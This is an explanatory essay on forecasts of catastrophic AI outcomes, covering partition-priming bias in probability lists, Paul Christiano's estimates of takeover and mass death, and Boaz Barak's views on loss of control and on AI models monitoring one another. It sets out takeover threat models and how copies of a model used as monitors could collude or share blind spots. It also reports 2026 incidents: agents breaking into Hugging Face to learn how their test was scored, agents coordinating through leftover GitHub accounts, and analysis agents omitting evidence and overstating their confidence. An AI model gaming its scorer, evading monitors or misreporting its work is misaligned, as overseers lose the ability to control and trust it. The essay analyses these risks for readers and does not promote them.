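Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed that people who see a list of options start by giving each one the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. They reported five studies of this bias in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. The first two found it both for separate events and for continuous quantities such as temperature. The next two found that it shrinks as people know more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis, a field that studies how to get good probability estimates from people, showed the same bias.

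Fox and Clemen also considered other explanations. Listing an event might bring it to mind, people might be unsure what a category covers, or they might give the answer they think the researcher wants. They concluded that none of these could fully account for the results.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four studies from Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) with 603 Americans recruited online. They found partition priming again in scenarios from three of the studies, but the effect was weaker.

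The bias also appears in market prices. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which people traded on the temperature in Münster, Germany. The price for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius averaged 0.354 and the price for 24 degrees or more averaged 0.496, for a total of 0.85. When a single option covered 20 degrees or more, its price averaged 0.707. Splitting the outcome in two raised its implied probability by 14 percentage points. The average gap was about 15 points across all the weather events, 23 for sport and 27 for finance.

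A simple formula shows what this could do to forecasts of AI. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model in which a person's stated probability is a weighted mix of two things, the support they see for the event and a prior belief that treats all the options alike. With *n* options and a weight *w* on equal shares, this becomes:

stated probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × real belief

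Ines, the invented forecaster, puts extinction by AI by 2100 at 4%, a takeover that people survive at 16%, and permanent rule by a small group at 16%. Her total for bad outcomes is 36%. Suppose that *w* is a quarter, a figure chosen only for illustration. Her answer then depends on the list she gets:

| Options on the list | Her stated total for bad outcomes | Her stated figure for extinction |
|---|---|---|
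| AI-Fizzle, Futurama, Singularia and "AI goes badly" | 33% | (not listed) |
| The five worlds, with both non-extinction disasters under AI-Dystopia | 37% | 8% |
| Eight options: three kinds of extinction, takeover with survivors, rule by a small group, and the three better worlds | 43% | 12% |

Her opinions are the same in every row. The five-worlds list doubles her figure for extinction, and splitting extinction into deliberate killing, death as a by-product and a war between obedient AIs triples it. Someone who wanted to reassure people could split the good outcomes instead. If the list had four kinds of Singularia and did not split the two bad worlds, her total for bad outcomes would fall back to 33%.

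The pull toward an equal share matters most for small probabilities. With the same weight, someone who shared Aaronson's 2% estimate for Paperclipalypse would report 6.5%. The 16.5% on Metaculus is already close to an equal share, so undoing the pull would lower it only to about 15%. All five Metaculus figures lie between 11.8% and 27.1%, which could reflect either a drift toward 20% or real uncertainty about which world is coming. Since knowledge weakens the bias and nobody knows much about the world of 2050, the drift is probably fairly strong here. A test would be to give similar forecasters lists that split the same futures differently and see whether the totals change.

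Yudkowsky warned about this bias on his own market, which asks why things went well if human-level AI turns out okay and lists 15 possible reasons, labelled A to O. The market's description cautions that people assign more probability to a category when it is unpacked into many parts, even though unpacking it need not make it more likely. The market's prices can't show the effect on his overall view, because it covers only futures that turn out well. He was worried about the impression that a long list of good outcomes would leave. One user replied that there are even more ways for things to go well than he had listed, and that reality would be very unimpressed by his arguments for doom, but the length of a list doesn't establish a probability for either side.

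## Paul Christiano's split between takeover, mass death and a ruined future

Paul Christiano made his own categories of AI outcomes, while forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold have to use Aaronson and Barak's. Before he turned to AI, he worked with Aaronson on quantum money, a design for banknotes that would be physically impossible to copy, but his estimates of catastrophe are far higher than Aaronson's. In April 2023 he quoted a few percentages on a podcast, and people misread them. He then wrote out his answers to several versions of the question people kept asking him about how likely a really bad outcome from AI is.

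### Two distinctions and a list

Christiano separated dying from having a bad future because he thought AI systems might well take over without killing everyone. He defined a takeover as an outcome where AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share human values or care a lot about helping us. He thought such a future might not be terrible, but he expected it to be pretty bad on average because humanity would have given up control over its destiny.

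He also separated dying now from dying later. People might survive AI itself but soon die from something else, such as a more destructive war, because AI and other technologies had sped up change so much. He wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI", but he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. Aaronson had struggled with the question of when a catastrophe counts as AI's doing. Christiano avoided it by listing these deaths separately.

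| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| AI that humans build takes over | 15% |
| That AI doesn't take over, but smarter AI that it builds does | 7% |
| **Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| They die because of a takeover | 11% |
| They die for other reasons | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within 10 years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
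| Takeover, as above | 22% |
| Mass death without a takeover, as above | 9% |
| Ruin in some other way | 15% |

"Powerful" means powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half. The last line covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during very fast change. The three totals overlap, so adding them would count some outcomes more than once.

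Christiano counted the whole 9% chance of mass death without a takeover as ruin, which assumes that a disaster that kills most people usually kills the rest too. He admitted to a commenter that this was imprecise. If the survivors recovered in half of those cases, his 46% estimate for a ruined future would fall to about 42%.

### What the percentages assume

Christiano's figures for mass death and a ruined future cover a period that begins when someone builds powerful AI. He attached no such condition to the 22% for takeover, but he added it to the others to reach 46%, and he told a commenter that almost all of the takeover risk falls within ten years of powerful AI. The whole list is therefore best read as assuming that powerful AI arrives, and it gives no date for that. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano on his podcast in October 2023, and the episode notes, *Paul Christiano*, give Christiano's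 timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. At those odds, there is about a 9% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2040 and leads to a takeover, and about an 18% chance that it arrives by then and leads to a ruined future of any kind.

The list also allows for people trying to prevent disaster. If nobody made any effort, Christiano thought the chance that human-built AI would take over was about 50%, compared with 15% on his list. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%. He therefore expected ordinary precautions to remove more than two thirds of the risk from the first powerful systems, though he conceded that "no effort" was hard to define. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their products under control, and he thought those reasons alone might be enough.

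Christiano asked readers to treat all of these numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. One way to apply his caveat is to round each number to the nearest step on a rough scale of 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The 22% for takeover and the 46% for a ruined future then both become 30%, the 9%, 11% and 15% all become 10%, and Aaronson's 2% becomes 3%. This rounding removes most of the differences within Christiano's list but leaves a large gap between him and Aaronson.

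### Why people might survive a takeover

Christiano estimates that most people would survive in half of AI takeovers. Nate Soares had argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humanity would kill everyone. He reasoned that it could use the energy in living things, and that the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect its power. It would also be safer for the AI to kill people because they might build another superintelligence, which could become a rival.

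Christiano replied under the essay that a takeover was more like 50% than 99% likely to involve billions of deaths, and that Soares should put numbers on the AI's incentives. He guessed that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main drawback of sparing them would be the delay from keeping the Earth livable while industry expanded at enormous speed, which he guessed was about a month. Because the AI would gain so little by killing people, he argued, even a very weak preference for or against them would decide whether it did. He compared this to humanity, which would happily spend a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on preserving the environment or on respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in.

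Christiano's evidence that an AI might care even that much was that humans, the only intelligent species we know of, devote more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. Soares and Yudkowsky attributed this to a string of accidents in human history, but Christiano thought that a list of ten such accidents made kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have accidents of their own. AI companies also train their systems to imitate people and to seem kind. One counterargument Christiano found compelling was that evolution shaped people's feelings while they were still fairly stupid, whereas companies keep training an AI as it gets smarter and might eventually train the kindness out.

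Christiano told Patel that a stranger argument also gave some reason to think AI might spare people. An AI that is about to kill everyone can't rule out that it is in a simulation, run by humans who succeeded in controlling AI and are testing what it would do if it had the chance. If those humans give a billionth of the universe to AIs that spare people, sparing them is a good bet, since it takes almost no resources. The argument works only if the AI accepts some unusual reasoning about decisions and people in a good future bother to reward it. Soares said that a related idea looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he examined it closely.

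Christiano still gave mass death even odds because he saw other reasons an AI might kill people. He thought the most likely was war between AI systems, where a month's delay could be fatal to one side even though it is trivial for a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it. A fairly weak AI might also kill people to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to make sure of winning. Or an AI might want the whole Earth as a data centre, or dislike humans. By his reasoning, a faint dislike would be enough to kill people, just as a faint liking would be enough to save them. The models that turned malicious after training on insecure code show that dislike is possible. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a later analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts Soares's point that people would die if the AIs had all the power and no motive to keep them alive,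 but adds that even misaligned AIs might have such a motive.

Soares answered that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, because there are so many ways to care. An AI that granted every wish might leave only the most careful people alive and well, and one that satisfied a baby's present desires might never let the baby grow up. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI's other preferences would distort any fondness it had for people, so it would probably want to alter the ones it kept.

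These are good reasons to doubt people would be happy after a takeover, but weaker reasons to think they would all be dead. Christiano didn't claim that they would be happy, and he classed every takeover as a ruined future. He said he would care about AI risk almost as much whether the chance of death was 10%, 50% or 90%. But one commenter pointed out that most people care far more about whether their families will die than about who ends up controlling the galaxies, and that Soares's side should not speak as if death were nearly certain.

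Another commenter thought that an AI that killed more than 99% of people would kill everyone about two-thirds of the time, though he later decided that both outcomes were notably less likely. Christiano's 20% includes disasters that kill far fewer than 99% of people, so at that ratio his figure for extinction would be at most about 13%. That is roughly six times Aaronson's 2%, whereas the 20% is ten times as high and the 46% is 23 times as high.

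### Losing control by degrees

Christiano described to Patel two ways an AI might acquire a motive for takeover. In the first, a company rewards a system for good results on many tasks, and the system learns to seek whatever produces the reward. In the real world, the surest way to get a high reward may be to seize control of the process that assigns it. In the second, a system wants something unrelated to reward and behaves well only because it knows it is in training. He thought GPT-4 was about capable enough for researchers to coax out weak examples of the reward-seeking kind, and that GPT-5 might provide convincing ones.

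AI systems could do little harm without the means to act on their motives. In Christiano's median story, people give them those means over a fair amount of time. AI systems run businesses that deal mainly with other AI systems, so humans lose track of why any decision is a good one. People can still see whether a company made money and train its AI to make more, but they can't tell it what they really want because they no longer understand the choices it faces. Eventually something goes obviously wrong, and either people correct it or the failures escalate rapidly. He thought the last stage was reasonably likely to be abrupt.

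Patel asked why people wouldn't just turn the AI off. Christiano expected competition to stop them long before any AI could. A country whose robots are holding off an invasion can't switch them off just because they start behaving strangely. It would have deployed systems it barely understood because others might be doing so more recklessly. But if humans keep AI out of their armies, an escaped AI that ignores this limit gains an advantage over them, which grows as AI improves. He thought such an AI would almost certainly find human helpers. Some would be fooled or coerced, but others might knowingly accept a takeover if they didn't expect to die in it.

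Aaronson also expected AI to become dangerous gradually, which gave him hope because people would see clumsy failures before competent ones. In Christiano's story, people could see the early failures and still be unable to act. His median story also avoids a common objection, because it doesn't depend on AI developing uncontrollable abilities overnight. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Meta, called such a sudden change "utterly impossible" in spring 2023.

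### Three headline figures for one man

Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, prompted the list. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, quoted two of Christiano's remarks from the show. Christiano gave maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and he said that the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be "more up to" 50-50. The 10–20% corresponds to the 11% on his list, and the 50-50 corresponds to the 46%. The second figure is higher because it covers a broader event that includes the first.

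A reporter could therefore choose between figures that differ by a factor of about four, and some accounts also changed the event being estimated. Hoffman promoted the episode in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* by describing the 10–20% as the chance that misaligned AI leads to a catastrophic outcome for the human race, which leaves out the deaths and could apply to any takeover. The headline of Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave only the top of the range. The 10–20% was already circulating in March 2023, when Scott Alexander compared people's estimates in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. He listed it three lines below Aaronson's 2%, as if both men had answered the same question.

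More than half of Christiano's 46% covers disasters without an AI takeover. People often quote the figure as his chance that AI destroys humanity, which is misleading. Much of the 24 points for disasters without a takeover is harm people might do to themselves and one another when everything is changing too fast. One commenter couldn't find a short name for the whole category, because "AI risk" no longer seemed to fit. Another was surprised that Christiano thought humanity was nearly as likely to wreck its future in some other way as to lose it to AI. A third was more sceptical of disasters without a takeover, arguing that the world is robust and that derailing it would take active effort. He also gave one-third of his probability to outcomes that fit none of his categories, which Christiano's list did not do.

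### Where his categories fall in the five worlds

In Christiano's estimates, nearly all AI takeovers happen within ten years of powerful AI, so a reader can split his list into outcomes that don't overlap and compare them with Aaronson and Barak's scheme.

| Outcome after powerful AI | Probability | Closest of the five worlds |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | Paperclipalypse, if nobody survives |
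| AI takes over and most people live | 11% | None |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | Paperclipalypse if nobody survives, otherwise AI-Dystopia |
| People ruin the future in some other way | 15% | Mostly AI-Dystopia |
| None of these | 54% | Futurama or Singularia |

Christiano considers a takeover that most people survive as likely as one that kills most people. The five worlds don't include the first outcome, though some versions of it might look like Singularia. An AI that left people a billionth of the universe would make them far richer than they are now, but they would have no say over the rest.

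Someone with exactly Christiano's opinions could put 11% on Paperclipalypse and 35% on AI-Dystopia in the five-worlds scheme, or 31% and 15%, depending on how they classified the doubtful cases. That 20-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between the two Manifold markets' prices for Paperclipalypse, 7% and 30%, so a gap of that size does not necessarily mean that traders disagree about the future.

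The good outcomes don't fit the five worlds neatly either. Christiano's list rules out AI-Fizzle by assuming powerful AI. He told Patel that he typically imagines a future in which people live on their investments while AI systems run companies and fight wars on their behalf. States still compete, and people take generations to decide whether to hand the world over to machines. This resembles Futurama because AI still serves people and civilisation is recognisable, but it is closer to Singularia because nobody needs to work.

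### What he has said since

In September 2026, Christiano estimated a 4% chance of losing control over one year and 15% over three. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* quotes him as expecting humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". He considered the problem urgent because AI may soon automate AI research. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports his view that full automation could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

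In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, which appear in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He told the audience that others might put the risk at 10%, 50% or 90%, and that no set of similar past events could settle the question. He thought the odds would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

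He had given much the same 50% in 2023 for a world that made no effort to avoid a takeover. His biggest change is in how soon he expects powerful AI. His 2023 figures imply about a 3% chance that it arrives by 2030 and leads to a takeover, well below the 15% he now gives for loss of control over three years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the most obvious way he has been wrong is that things have moved much faster than he anticipated. In that interview he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if development doesn't slow down. Multiplying that third by his old 50% gives about 17%, which fits his remark that the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. With the precautions he actually expected, he said it was "more like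 a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which is compatible with the 4% he gave in September.

One of his Toronto remarks implies a much higher number. He said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so a typical listener's chance of dying in an AI accident would have to be at least about that high. If half of all takeovers kill most people, as he thought in 2023, the chance of a takeover would have to be around 50%. He may now expect takeovers to be deadlier, or he may have been counting other accidents or speaking loosely.

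Christiano's account of AI motives has held up better than his timing. In 2023 he worried about systems that seek control over whatever process scores them, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test's scorer worked. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks humanity could find it hard to recover from a similar incident with a much more capable model, and suspects that many people will not believe this. The AI might instead seek nothing more once it got its reward, or people might notice in time. The July agents took over the system running their test, but nobody has seen AI agents try to hold on to power against determined human opposition. The incident therefore supports his view of what such systems want much more than his view of whether they would win.

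Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI could worsen serious dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Christiano warns about losing control, and he told the Toronto audience only that many people would be reasonably likely to die, so Marcus could be right about extinction and Christiano about takeover.

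## Boaz Barak on loss of control and an unprepared society

Boaz Barak has written about losing control of AI since before he joined OpenAI, but unlike Christiano, he doesn't seem to have published a probability for it. In *You will be OK*, posted on January 1, 2026, he told young LessWrong readers that being OK was the most likely outcome, while allowing for futures in which nobody is. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, posted on his blog Windows on Theory in July 2026, he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would avoid a really bad result. Both statements are consistent with a risk as low as 1% or as high as 40%.

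The few figures in Barak's online replies seem to be other people's estimates. He told a commenter whose profile gave a p(doom) of 92% that he had meant his opinion piece on AI for the other 8%. In another reply he said the same piece covered only "3% of the probability space", apparently using a second reader's odds. He has also written that he is not a superforecaster (someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and doesn't pretend to be one.

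He does give reasons, and their emphasis has shifted. In 2022 he argued mainly that AI would not be able to take over, but by 2026 he was at least as worried about what governments, companies and voters would do with it.

### Why planning far ahead might not pay

A week before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Barak and Ben Edelman, another computer scientist, published *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They granted much of what people who fear a takeover assume. They expected AI to surpass humans within a few decades at programming, hacking and some parts of science. They also assumed, for the sake of argument, that a single system could be far better than today's humans in many fields at once. But they doubted that such a system could beat people who also had AI.

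Unlike a chess champion playing a machine, people defending their control of the world would have AI systems to help them write secure code and simulate what an enemy might do. Barak and Edelman therefore compared humans who direct AIs with short-term goals against an AI with long-term goals of its own. They imagined two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI.

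A short-term goal, in their sense, produces something people can judge on its own merits, such as a won game of chess, a bridge design or a program that passes its tests. A long-term goal has a horizon like that of taking over the world, which would require planning over a long time and among very many people. Picking shares to earn the most next week is a short-term goal, while finding the strategy that will make a company most valuable in ten years is a long-term one, because nobody can be confident in the strategy until the company has carried it out.

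Barak and Edelman argued that AI could take control only if somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals and, in several important fields, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. They were willing to accept the first condition. If the second is false, people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems with short-term goals, and a rebellious AI would have to defeat humans whom those systems had made much stronger. They made six claims against the second condition.

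The central claim is that intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. A supercomputer forecasts the weather a few days ahead far better than a rule of thumb does, but it loses this advantage over longer periods because small disturbances grow until the weather is unpredictable. Companies and countries also depend on many people who are hard to predict. Beyond some horizon, even the most intelligent planner should therefore do no better than a sensible one.

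As evidence, they cited the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, where the average is 5:

| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyer or judge | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Doctor | 7.4 | 640,000 |

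Heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman reasoned that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, but the average head of a large company is in about the top fifth. However, the scores rise with the size of the company, which fits poorly with the idea that intelligence matters less when plans involve more people. The comparison with doctors is weak because medical schools, unlike company boards, select for exam results. All of these men are also within the ordinary human range, so their scores are little evidence about a mind far outside it.

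Barak and Edelman also argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) gets no useful signal if it reaches a dead end before the reward. If each step carries a 5% chance of a dead end, 36% of attempts at a 20-step task avoid one, but only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task and about one in 29,000 at a 200-step task do. They therefore expected companies to build powerful systems by training them on short tasks, such as predicting the next word. They doubted that learning on the job would change such a system much, since a worker takes in only about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year and a future AI might train on a trillion. They called that 5 million years of reading. The correct figure is 500,000, but their argument still holds.

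They thought that a system trained on short tasks wouldn't reliably develop a long-term goal unless the goal helped with those tasks. They imagined an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score that day and collect easy rewards from then on. They thought it wouldn't, because its training rewards each task separately. GPT-3, an early language model, is a similar case. Once a text has repeated "blah" ten times, the next "blah" is easy to predict, so a model that aimed for the highest total score might write "blah" forever, but GPT-3 doesn't.

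They also expected that scientists could extract useful short-term components from an AI with long-term goals, and that limits on computing power would stop an AI from improving itself endlessly by rewriting its own code. They based the first point on a theme of their own field, that checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a system with a good plan should be able to explain it to someone less clever. For instance, an AI adviser might recommend that a company sell a product at a loss, and the managers could watch whether the company's market share grew. An AI chief executive would have to ask for blind trust, like a chess program that can justify giving up its queen only with a vast tree of possible replies. But the principle holds for problems in NP, and a winning strategy in chess doesn't seem to have a short proof. A winning strategy against humanity may not have one either.

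### Agents that work for days

One reader replied that an AI needs only one long-range plan that humans can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. Another objected to their treating scientists as short-term workers. Richard Hamilton outlined how to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

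AI has since moved toward that second reader's kind of work. In July 2026 Barak pointed to the OpenAI model that had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, and he wrote that the model could clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". But under the 2022 definition, a goal is short-term if people can judge the result without waiting years. A proof is therefore a short-term goal, because experts can check it as soon as it is finished, and so is a piece of software that takes an agent two days to write.

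Longer tasks therefore don't refute the essay, but they make it less reassuring. Reinforcement learning had succeeded in little besides games in 2022 and is now a routine part of training. An agent that can notice a mistake and go back can still finish the task, so its chance of completing a long task falls much more slowly than the 5% example suggests. A commenter on Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) expected the tasks of AI agents to grow from minutes to hours, days and months, with an AI called Bob rising from intern to manager of other Bobs. A company that let this happen could end up with an AI chief executive without ever deciding to appoint one.

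A takeover may not need much foresight. A sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage by correcting course along the way. Similarly, an AI that reacted faster than its opponents could gain ground through a long series of small successes in hacking and engineering, two of the fields where Barak and Edelman expected AI to be strongest. Their best remaining reply is that people would have equally fast AI systems on their side.

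That answer works only if those systems really are on the human side. In his March 2023 comment under Aaronson's post, Barak had doubted that AIs could keep pretending perfectly to be harmless. Researchers can investigate this question, which he made central to his later work.

### Six theses of January 2025

By early 2025 Barak expected AI to match humans in technical ability within two to four years, though he thought the economic effects would take much longer. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) he made six claims, deliberately without hedges:

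- AI safety will not take care of itself. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the industry needed 50 years to cut its death rate by a factor of roughly 100, and AI will not allow 50 years.
- An AI scientist will not solve the problem for us. By the time one exists, companies will already have put powerful agents to work in risky places, and there is probably no single brilliant idea for it to find.
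- Alignment means reasonable compliance with rules. It does not mean love of humanity.
- Detecting dangerous behaviour matters more than preventing it.
- Researchers can align AI systems without understanding their inner workings, and understanding them would not be enough.
- Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

Barak's view of alignment is nearly the opposite of the one that OpenAI managers asked Aaronson to formalise. Barak wants AI systems to follow detailed written rules, and to fill any gaps in a way that a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He accepts that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Without such an AI, two states' obedient AI systems could fight a war that killed everyone.

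He borrowed his argument for detection from Butler Lampson, a former colleague at Microsoft Research, who used to say that an alarm protects a house better than a lock does. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. Someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting an answer. If a monitor notices only 10% of such requests, but a single detection leads to an investigation, the chance of escaping notice after 20 requests is 12%. Both figures assume that attempts are independent. Refusals also block honest users, since nine out of ten people who ask a given biology question might be researchers.

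A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* agreed with its claim about detection but not with the argument for it. The reader thought that misuse by customers made up a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful AI. In the reader's view, detection mattered more because catching an AI scheming would be good evidence that might change what organisations do. Barak's approach would also miss some misuse, since nobody is monitoring a terrorist who runs a freely available model on his own computers.

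The boldest of the six claims is that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence. Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is Kim Jong Un's North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A state with such weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is isolated and ranks 178th in income per person. Barak treats intelligence, to a first approximation, as computing power, and thinks the world stays safe as long as defenders have a large enough advantage in it over attackers. He therefore accepts that a single superintelligence with no rivals would doom us if it wanted to destroy humanity.

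He also rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will be devastated by default. He expected well-behaved AIs to discover dangerous inventions first and give people time to prepare. A commenter replied that the number of people one evil person can kill seems to have risen with technology throughout history.

A more serious problem is that states and AI systems go wrong in different ways. Kim's misrule doesn't make South Korea's government any worse. But if a leading company trains a model with a hidden flaw, it will run an enormous number of copies of that model, and some of them will probably be guarding against the others.

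### Can AI systems watch each other?

In March 2026 Barak addressed this problem in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. The graphs are "fake" because they sketch his intuitions. He wrote that AI's capabilities were still growing exponentially, and that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but too slowly for the riskier jobs people were giving them. The most important good news, in his view, was that he saw no "very significant scheming or collusion in models". He thought developers could therefore use one model to monitor another, even on work that people could not reliably check.

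In July, Barak named the idea "bounded misalignment". He wrote that current models lie, cut corners and disobey, but that their failures have something to do with the task they were given. A model may satisfy the letter of a request and ignore its point, or break an obvious rule in order to finish. Generally, it doesn't pretend to do one job while pursuing another. He said in a footnote that he was neither defining the term precisely nor proving that it described today's models.

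In replies to readers, Barak said that a professor would be foolish to let a student proctor his twin brother's exam, yet developers regularly have one copy of a model monitor another. He argued that this works because each copy does the task it is given, whether that is writing a program or reporting on it. If the copies shared a hidden agenda, a hundred monitors would be no better than one, because they and the agent would all agree on what to report.

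Without such an agenda, developers can add monitors until they are nearly certain of catching a failure, as long as the monitors err independently. If each monitor misses 20% of failures, five together miss about one in 3,000. But the monitors are copies of one model, so they could make the same mistakes without conspiring. If no copy can detect 5% of failures, a thousand monitors will still miss that 5%. Barak suggests varying the monitors' instructions, which would help with some of these blind spots. Monitors from a different company would probably help with more.

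Events later in 2026 partly tested his claim. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July coordinated, but they also clashed and duplicated work. In August the security expert Schneier (2026) described a report on another test. In that test, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Schneier thought the models had found loopholes in their instructions and had not broken any rules.

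In both cases agents on similar tasks helped one another, which is less alarming than a monitor covering up for the agent it is watching. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which was apparently about the test's scorer, fits Barak's description of a failure related to the task. But "collusion" in his March post could easily include agents that team up without being asked. After August his claim holds only in the narrower sense he explained in his replies.

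OpenAI said that software reading the agents' chains of thought (their written reasoning) would have alerted security more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. That is encouraging about the technique, but it reflects poorly on OpenAI that the software was not running. MINT Research also reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents used to analyse the transcripts repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and sounded too confident. Barak expects ordinary failures like these, and a monitor that makes them could still miss an attack.

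Barak, who works on OpenAI's alignment team and calls himself obviously biased, says that people across the company have heard the "warning shots". He doesn't expect outsiders to take OpenAI's word for that.

He has also said that two things would change his mind about monitoring. The first is behaviour that only a lasting goal could explain, one the model keeps whether it is acting, monitoring or doing anything else. The second is developers running AI as one entity that remembers everything and talks to everybody. He thinks that would be a bad idea, but companies have a reason to move towards it, because an assistant that knows everything about a business is more useful than a hundred that each know a little.

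In the July essay, Barak also considers what happens when AI systems build their successors. He imagines the level of misalignment changing continuously according to a differential equation, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the level stayed constant. If each generation passes on 90% of its misalignment, about a third is left after ten generations, while at 110% the level grows to more than two and a half times the original. He is optimistic that developers can reduce misalignment through hard work and investment, without new discoveries, but concedes that this remains to be seen.

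For the same reason, Barak finds the takeover story in *AI 2027* much more realistic than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the book, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training, escapes and spreads a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power to find a cure. In *AI 2027*, each AI agent in a series helps to build the next, until one deliberately makes its successor more misaligned. This scenario depends less on a sudden jump in ability. Barak can't rule it out, but he expects that people would see warning signs on the way.

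### How 2030 could go wrong

In the July essay, Barak asks readers to imagine that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly by 2030, or perhaps 2040, and considers how that might have happened. Loss of control is only one of his scenarios, which can overlap.

| Scenario | What happens | Barak's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | People use AI to cripple vital computer systems | AI will probably help defenders more in the end, though attackers may adopt it sooner |
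| Biological and similar weapons | AI gives attackers knowledge they lack | Less certain whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Loss of control | AI disempowers people or harms them on a huge scale | Possible, with warning signs |
| Concentration of power | A few people take over a democracy | One of his greatest concerns |
| Authoritarian states gain the upper hand | AI shifts the balance of power away from democracies | The US and its allies need to keep their lead |
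| "Hot mess" | Many lesser failures combine | The likeliest way for things to go badly |

Barak is fairly relaxed about cyberattacks because he thinks AI will make programming cheap enough for companies to build new features and secure them too. Companies now underinvest in security because they make money from features and often lose little when a bug harms somebody else. A hospital that can't afford a security team could have AI doing that work around the clock. Biological attacks worry him more, since many people may be able to get the materials and lack only the knowledge. Freely available models will eventually supply that knowledge, so he sees a model's refusal to help as a way to gain time for faster vaccines, early detection of new viruses and checks on DNA orders.

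Barak thinks a democracy would not tolerate a "permanent underclass" of people whose labour AI had made worthless, because voters would make the government act. This argument depends on elections still mattering. In a later reply, he conceded that leaders can get away with unpopular policies until those policies hurt voters financially.

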